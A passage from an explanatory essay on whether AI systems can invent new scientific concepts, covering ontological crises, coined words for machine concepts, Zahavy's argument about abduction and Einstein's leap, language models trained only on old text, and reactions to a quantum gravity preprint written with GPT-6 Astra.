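De Blanc chooses φ so that each model can predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that there are five. The method matches the right-hand ends of the old and new corridors, so the agent still goes to the intended place.

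The answer is less obvious if the agent originally wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. De Blanc's φ then gives full value to the fourth of the five squares and about half to the middle one. That may be a sensible compromise, but nobody decided that the middle square was half as good. The two corridors are also very similar. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

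The same difficulty would arise if an AI system made decisions using categories that people do not have. Suppose a hospital's system prioritizes patients with a high value of some learned feature. Doctors have views about prioritizing the sickest or youngest patients, but they cannot judge this policy until they know what the feature represents.

People have been through ontological crises too. When ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, doctors and lawmakers had to reconsider what counted as death. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values in such situations, since an agent meant to serve human values would need to do something similar.

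### Teaching concepts and inventing words for them

The chess experiment supports a more hopeful view, because people learned from concepts they had not supplied. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects the experiment to AI researcher Collin Burns's argument that methods without human labels should keep working on systems more capable than people.

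Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words, or *neologisms*, for machine concepts. A good word would be general enough to reuse, specific enough to be informative, and just beyond what people already understand. A new word would also remind researchers not to assume they know what a feature means. For example, if a neuron roughly tracks whether a film review is positive, calling it "sentiment" hides the cases where it does something else.

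Researchers tried a simple version of this by adding made-up words to a language model and adjusting only the numbers that represent each new word. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own idea of a good answer, and using it in prompts gave the researchers some insight into which answers the model rated highly.

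*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) goes further by asking models to explain such words. After one word had been trained to produce wrong answers, the model's description of it correctly mentioned incorrect answers, though not every question led to a useful description. The researchers could check the description because they knew what they had trained the word to mean. For a concept that only the machine had, they would need another test, such as whether the description helps people predict what the model will do.

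One objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express any concept that people could understand. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true but consider it impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they could not easily form words such as "houseboat". Another objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap will probably widen once machines do things that people cannot. But a system can outperform people through faster calculation alone, so greater ability does not necessarily widen the gap. AlphaZero, for example, surpassed every human player and still developed many human chess concepts.

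Teaching a concept solves only part of de Blanc's problem. Chess players already agree that the aim is to win, so a new concept only helps them pursue that aim. If a concept concerned a new kind of harm or benefit, people would have to understand it and then decide how much it mattered to them.

New discoveries within old categories can also require new value judgements. Researchers have used Evo 2 to design working phages that do not exist in nature. Phages are an old category, but people still have to decide whether to release a particular new one into a hospital or a river. They can at least discuss that decision in familiar terms, such as which bacteria the phage kills and whether it could spread. A new category, on the other hand, may not raise any question of value. Murmurations changed what number theorists study without requiring anyone to reconsider what they care about.

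## Could an AI make a leap like Einstein's?

The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits predicted the planets' motion almost perfectly without arriving at Newton's concept of gravity. Albert Einstein replaced that concept in 1915 with general relativity, in which gravity is a curvature of space and time rather than a force. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) uses the history of this theory to argue that language models lack a kind of reasoning that scientists need to invent theories. Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaProof, so he is not a sceptic about AI in general.

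### Deduction, induction and abduction

Zahavy takes his three kinds of reasoning from Peirce, who illustrated them with a bag of beans. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion, as when someone who knows that every bean in the bag is white concludes, without looking, that a handful from it is white. In induction, someone takes out many handfuls, sees only white beans and concludes that the whole bag is white. In abduction, someone finds white beans on the table beside the bag and guesses that they came from it.

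Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction, because training a network means finding patterns in data, and is quickly mastering deduction. He thinks it still lacks the harder form of abduction, which requires inventing a cause that nobody has yet described. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that he accepts models can do the easier form, choosing the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. Peirce's example is also of the easier form, because the bag that explains the beans is already known.

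### Why prediction errors did not lead to general relativity

A network learns by making its prediction errors smaller, and Newton's theory offered it very few. Take falling objects. An object's gravitational mass, m<sub>g</sub>, determines how strongly the Earth pulls it, and its inertial mass, m<sub>i</sub>, determines how hard it is to accelerate. If g is the strength of the Earth's gravity, a dropped object accelerates at

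$$a=\frac{m_g}{m_i}\,g$$

All objects therefore fall at the same rate if the two masses are always equal. Newton confirmed this equality with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later did so to one part in a billion. Newton's theory did not explain why the masses were equal, but a program that only compared predictions with measurements would not have detected that gap.

The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turned 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century and covers 538 million arcseconds, so the theory was wrong by less than one part in 12 million. Astronomers suspected that a hidden planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. The guess was sensible because they had found Neptune in 1846 by reasoning the same way about Uranus.

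Some researchers think of discovery as compression, and Zahavy argues that a program built on that idea would also have preferred the hidden planet. Such a program looks for the theory T that minimises the length of the theory plus the length of a list of the ways in which the data D depart from it:

$$L(T)+L(D\mid T)$$

Suppose Newton's theory takes 1,000 bits to state and Mercury's departures from it take another 200. Adding a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, takes 100 bits and accounts for the departures, for a total of 1,100. If the shortest description wins, a theory of curved spacetime that takes 5,000 bits loses. It would win only after other measurements had added thousands of bits of departures that no planet could explain, and most of those measurements came after 1915.

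### The physicist in the lift

In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel any gravity. Zahavy describes a related thought experiment, in which a physicist stands in a sealed lift that accelerates steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment. From inside, they appear to fall exactly as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that nobody in a small closed box can tell gravity from acceleration, which physicists call the equivalence principle. It also explains why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Once the hammer and the feather are released, only the floor accelerates, so their masses make no difference.

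The principle also leads to new predictions. Light crosses a lift 3 metres wide in 10 nanoseconds. If the lift accelerates upwards at the same rate as objects fall on Earth, the floor rises about 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> metres relative to the light in that time, so to the physicist the ray seems to drop by less than the width of a proton. If acceleration and gravity are equivalent, gravity must bend light as well. Near the Sun the bending is large enough to measure, and astronomers measured it during the eclipse of 1919.

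Zahavy thinks that Einstein found the principle by simulating a physical experience in his mind, and that a language model cannot do this because it has only descriptions of falling. He suggests giving AI systems *world models*, simulated environments in which an agent can act and see what happens. DeepMind's Genie is an early example. An agent in a future version might cut a lift's cable and notice that everything inside starts to float.

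Zahavy is more optimistic about the rest of Einstein's work. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Correcting the mistake took two years. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly find such an error, and could derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

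### Objections to Zahavy's argument

Einstein did have an error signal, but it came from theory rather than data. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly, so if the Sun vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit at once. But according to special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory, no influence travels faster than light, which takes about eight minutes to reach us from the Sun. Zahavy concedes that an AI system could spot such a contradiction, but replies that finding it does not tell anyone how to resolve it. The work of Gunnar Nordström, a Finnish physicist, supports his point. In 1912 and 1913 Nordström removed the same conflict with a simpler theory of gravity, but it predicted that gravity does not bend light, and observations of the 1919 eclipse ruled it out.

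Consistency was not enough, but the missing ingredient may not have been physical experience. The evidence that it was comes mostly from one person, Einstein, who recalled that words played no part in his thinking. Werner Heisenberg made progress in quantum mechanics in 1925 by no longer trying to picture an electron's orbit and working with tables of measurable quantities instead. Clausius spent nearly 15 years looking for the mathematical form of a statement about heat. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) agree with Zahavy that AI has not captured Einstein's way of working, but they emphasise abstract principles such as symmetry. A program could guess a symmetry, use computer algebra to derive its consequences and revise the guess if those consequences contradict each other. This method needs no simulated lift, though they also see promise in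 world models.

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Zahavy's view. In January, he gave as one reason for doubt that language models had trouble working out the rules of basic arithmetic. Ten months later, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Zahavy could answer that even a long proof is deduction, and that he tailored his proposal to the physical sciences. Some experts' reactions support this answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra constructed the first group that is not sofic, and Scientific American reports that the key step in the construction combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first but found the result less novel after studying it as he would a paper written by a human.

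Checking a proof is pure deduction, but finding one also requires guessing which intermediate statements are worth proving. Claude guessed that a chain of √X theta lifts could imitate a repeated zero, and later steps confirmed this. Such guessing resembles abduction, and here it involved no simulated physical experience. None of Gangloff's four routes to new mathematical concepts clearly requires such experience either.

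Still, Claude was working towards a famous statement and had a proof checker to test the result, whereas Einstein had to decide what the problem was and which assumptions to give up. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new frameworks. AI systems have produced examples of the first two. In February, for instance, GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and another OpenAI model then proved it (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics*, 2026). For new frameworks, Shalyt and colleagues put a question mark in place of an AI example.

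### Good students who do not ask questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a related complaint in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*. He was an excellent student who could always tell where the professor was going, but was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher because he could not question what he had learned. He thinks language models have the same weakness and that on current trends they will give us "a country of yes-men on servers". Copernicus, by contrast, contradicted nearly everything he had learned, which was roughly the equivalent of a model's training data.

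Before the proofs of 2026, Wolf predicted that AI would produce a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians. He said this would not change his mind, because somebody else would have posed the problem. The 2026 proofs therefore don't refute his view. However, OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture combined techniques from two fields of mathematics, which undermines his remark that models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts.

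His CRISPR example also weakens his argument. Biologists knew CRISPR as a bacterial immune system for years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Co-Scientist and Robin already propose new uses for known drugs, which is the same kind of step on a much smaller scale. The Copernicus half of his complaint has better support, since only about one in ten of the machine ideas in the 12-field experiment had a research question that wasn't in the papers supplied.

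Like Bisht and colleagues, Shalyt and colleagues blame this habit on training that favours the consensus of a field. An idea like Einstein's looks wrong to people who accept the consensus, and he worked on relativity for about a decade. They add that odd ideas are easy to come up with, but judging which one will be worth years of work is a rare skill, and scientists hardly ever write down how they do it.

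### Designing AI to revise frameworks

In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, a 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Alvin Djajadikerta warns of "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while scientists lose the ability to ask new kinds of question. His example is the physician William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in 1849. Farr found that people on low ground died more often and concluded that bad air collected there. In fact, low districts were closer to the polluted Thames. A network trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak well, but it could not have identified a waterborne microbe as the cause, because nobody had recorded one.

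The example slightly understates what statistics can do. In 1854 John Snow compared cholera deaths in houses supplied by different water companies. In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, there were 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among those whose water came from the dirty part of the river, and 37 per 10,000 among those supplied by a rival company with a cleaner source. Snow had not identified the microbe either, but he found that water carried the disease by collecting data on a different variable, each house's water supplier. An AI agent might do the same if it can request new data, which a network with a fixed dataset cannot do.

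Djajadikerta would like to build systems that look for better frameworks directly, but it is hard to know what to reward. Experiments are slow and may not decide between two theories, as with Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether, the supposed medium for light. One option is to reward simplicity. AI Feynman, a program that looks for the simplest equation to fit some data, recovered all 100 equations in a test set taken from Richard Feynman's lectures, where earlier software found 71. But physicists already knew those equations, and people had selected the variables. Another option is to reward analogy, as when Darwin borrowed the idea of competition for scarce resources from economics. But a theory can be simple and based on an analogy and still be wrong, as J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom was.

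His most original proposal is to experiment on the organisation of science. One could run many groups of AI agents, some small and isolated, others large and well connected, and see which reorganise their concepts more often. Someone would still have to recognise a good reorganisation, the same problem as Cao and Yang's verifier gap. To get around this, Shalyt and colleagues suggest placing the agents in artificial worlds whose hidden laws the designers know.

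### Testing a model on the past

Past discoveries also provide known answers to test against. The *Einstein Test* gives an AI system only the knowledge that existed before a great discovery and asks it to make that discovery. In the most detailed version, experts choose a breakthrough without telling the system's developers, assemble the earlier literature, and describe the problems that troubled scientists at the time. The system may ask for experimental results, which the experts provide if people of the period could have obtained them. It passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

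This standard causes trouble with special relativity. The theory says that someone moving at speed v assigns to an event at position x and time t the time

$$t'=\frac{t-vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

where c is the speed of light. The formula was known before Einstein's paper, but Zahavy notes that Henri Poincaré regarded t′ as a "fictitious time". Einstein's step was to say that t′ is simply time, as the moving person's clock measures it. At 60% of the speed of light, that clock advances 8 years while clocks at rest advance 10. A grader who checked only the formula would pass a system that had repeated Poincaré's work and missed the new concept.

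Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity independently, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing talkie*. But Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a complete collection of text up to 1911 would contain the step that Zahavy thinks language models cannot take. The model would mainly have to do the part he thinks they can do. A test of the leap itself would need text that stops before 1907.

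### The historical models so far

Several groups have trained language models on old text alone. Michael Hla built two, GPT-1900 and GPT-1905, each with 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1905*, the second learned from about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in books and newspapers. That text covers Lorentz's theory of electrons but not special relativity. Shalyt and colleagues cite Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test, but write that current systems do not seem to have captured Einstein's kind of discovery.

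Talkie-1930 is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its developers mention Hassabis's question as a research goal, but this model is unsuitable for his test because newspapers had covered general relativity by 1930. Researchers could instead test it on a later idea, such as Turing's definition of computation. When Willison asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a computer graphics format, it replied that such a picture "was generated in 1860".

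Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained another model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens. Their paper, *A Language Model from 1913*, compares it with several others, including GPT-1900 and Talkie-1930, on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
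| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

A model that does no better than guessing on the harder school questions will not invent general relativity, so its failure to do so would not be evidence about whether language models can make such leaps. The models also give poor accounts of events from before their cutoff. The best version of TypewriterLM gave both the right year and a correct account for only 6.2% of the events it was asked about.

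TypewriterLM was trained on far less text than modern models, and the supply of old text is finite. Llama 3.1, from 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 280 times as many. TypewriterLM's training text also contains little science. Scientific papers make up 70 million tokens, about 0.13% of the total. The text is all in English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he read wrote in German.

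*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, avoids the shortage by testing modern models. It rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms and asks the model to solve them. This allows a fair test of capable models, but the answer is still in the model's memory. A modern model that reads about a person in a falling box may recognise Einstein's lift without seeing the word "gravity".

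### How a success could mislead

A historical model might pass an Einstein Test because later knowledge had leaked into its training data. Luo and colleagues filtered their text carefully, but TypewriterLM still contained some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They filtered by catalogue date, which for a journal can be the year of its first issue, so some later volumes got through. In their test, the model correctly described and dated only about one in 1,000 events from after its cutoff, but a single article about relativity could be enough to invalidate an Einstein Test.

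Modern knowledge can also leak in when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Talkie's developers used Claude to judge its answers and to produce practice dialogues, and Hla trained GPT-1900 on answers that modern models had written. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers whose words came from an old source document or a short list of function words, though Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions.

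The examiner may give away even more in the prompt. Physicists in 1905 had hundreds of open problems, and an examiner who mentions only the speed of light and the failure to detect the ether has already chosen the right one for the model. Battleday and Gershman made the same criticism of the program that rediscovered oxygen. Repeated attempts also make chance matches more likely. If one vague answer in 2,000 happens to resemble the right idea, 10,000 answers will include about five, and a grader who knows modern physics may read more into them than they contain.

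A model that rejected every accepted theory would also pass some of these tests. One remedy is to include cases where the accepted theory was right. A good system should propose a new planet to explain the odd orbit of Uranus, but should eventually doubt Newton's theory of gravity when trying to explain Mercury's.

### A quantum theory of gravity, written with GPT-6 Astra

On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI, posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity, giving physicists a case to judge without already knowing the answer. Faisal (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* that Chandrasekaran is the only author of the 83-page preprint, and that GPT-6 Astra helped him with several calculations and proofs over some months, using about 400 million tokens.

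General relativity describes gravity, and quantum theory describes matter and the other forces. The usual way to combine them treats gravity as small ripples on a fixed background and expands every calculation in powers of G, the strength of gravity, but this gives infinite answers. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts from the surfaces that light traces out as it spreads from a point or converges on one. Two such surfaces can enclose a region of spacetime. He solves some of Einstein's equations on the surfaces without quantum rules, applies quantum rules to whatever can still vary, and joins neighbouring regions by adding up the possible states on their shared boundary. He reports that these sums are finite. The sum for a pair of gravitons (the quantum particles of gravity) appearing and disappearing becomes infinite only if one expands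 in G first.

A much simpler integral behaves the same way:

$$\int_1^\infty\frac{dk}{k\,(1+Gk)}=\ln\left(1+\frac1G\right)$$

For G = 0.01, this is about 4.6. But expanding in powers of G before integrating gives a first term of 1/k, whose integral is infinite.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who works on a rival theory, thinks the non-quantum part of the preprint looks sound but that the rest comes nowhere near establishing a quantum theory of gravity. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026), he proposes three checks for any such theory. It should derive the entropy of a black hole by counting the black hole's microscopic states, keep general relativity's central symmetry, under which the choice of coordinates makes no physical difference, and turn into general relativity at large scales. He finds that the preprint uses an older argument instead of the count, assumes the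 symmetry as an axiom, and obtains the large-scale limit from a quantity it never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a team of Claude agents list 21 known obstacles for theories of this type. The agents judged that the preprint solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim has not checked every detail of their work, so the three specific objections carry more weight than the tally.

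Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat* collects other reactions, which range from contempt to qualified admiration. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, dismissed the preprint as worthless and as publicity for OpenAI. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complained that it contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with published ideas. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri pointed out that the work in it would once have taken years.

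Farmer's complaint about testing matters because no program can verify a physical theory the way Lean verifies a proof. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), published a few days before the preprint, distinguishes explaining a known result, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit, from predicting a new one, as he did with the bending of starlight. Chandrasekaran's main checks are of the first kind, but they are weaker than Einstein's check against Mercury's orbit because he compares his results with other theorists' calculations of black hole entropy, which nobody has ever measured.

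Even if the theory is right, it would not clearly show an AI system making Einstein's leap. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that in October, while discussing another project, Chandrasekaran described a method in which the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the agents calculate, try alternatives and review the arguments. If he worked the same way here, he himself took the step that Zahavy thinks a language model cannot take.

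Woit's blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions* is kinder to another preprint written with GPT-6 Astra. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, wanted to describe certain particles on a grid of points, the form physicists use for computer calculations. Martin Lüscher had shown how to do this for a simpler class of forces. Craig proposed a strategy for extending that result and revised it several times with the model and outside experts. The model led the resulting proof. Woit considers this preprint more interesting for fundamental physics than Chandrasekaran's, although it set out to fill a gap in an existing theory, not to replace one.
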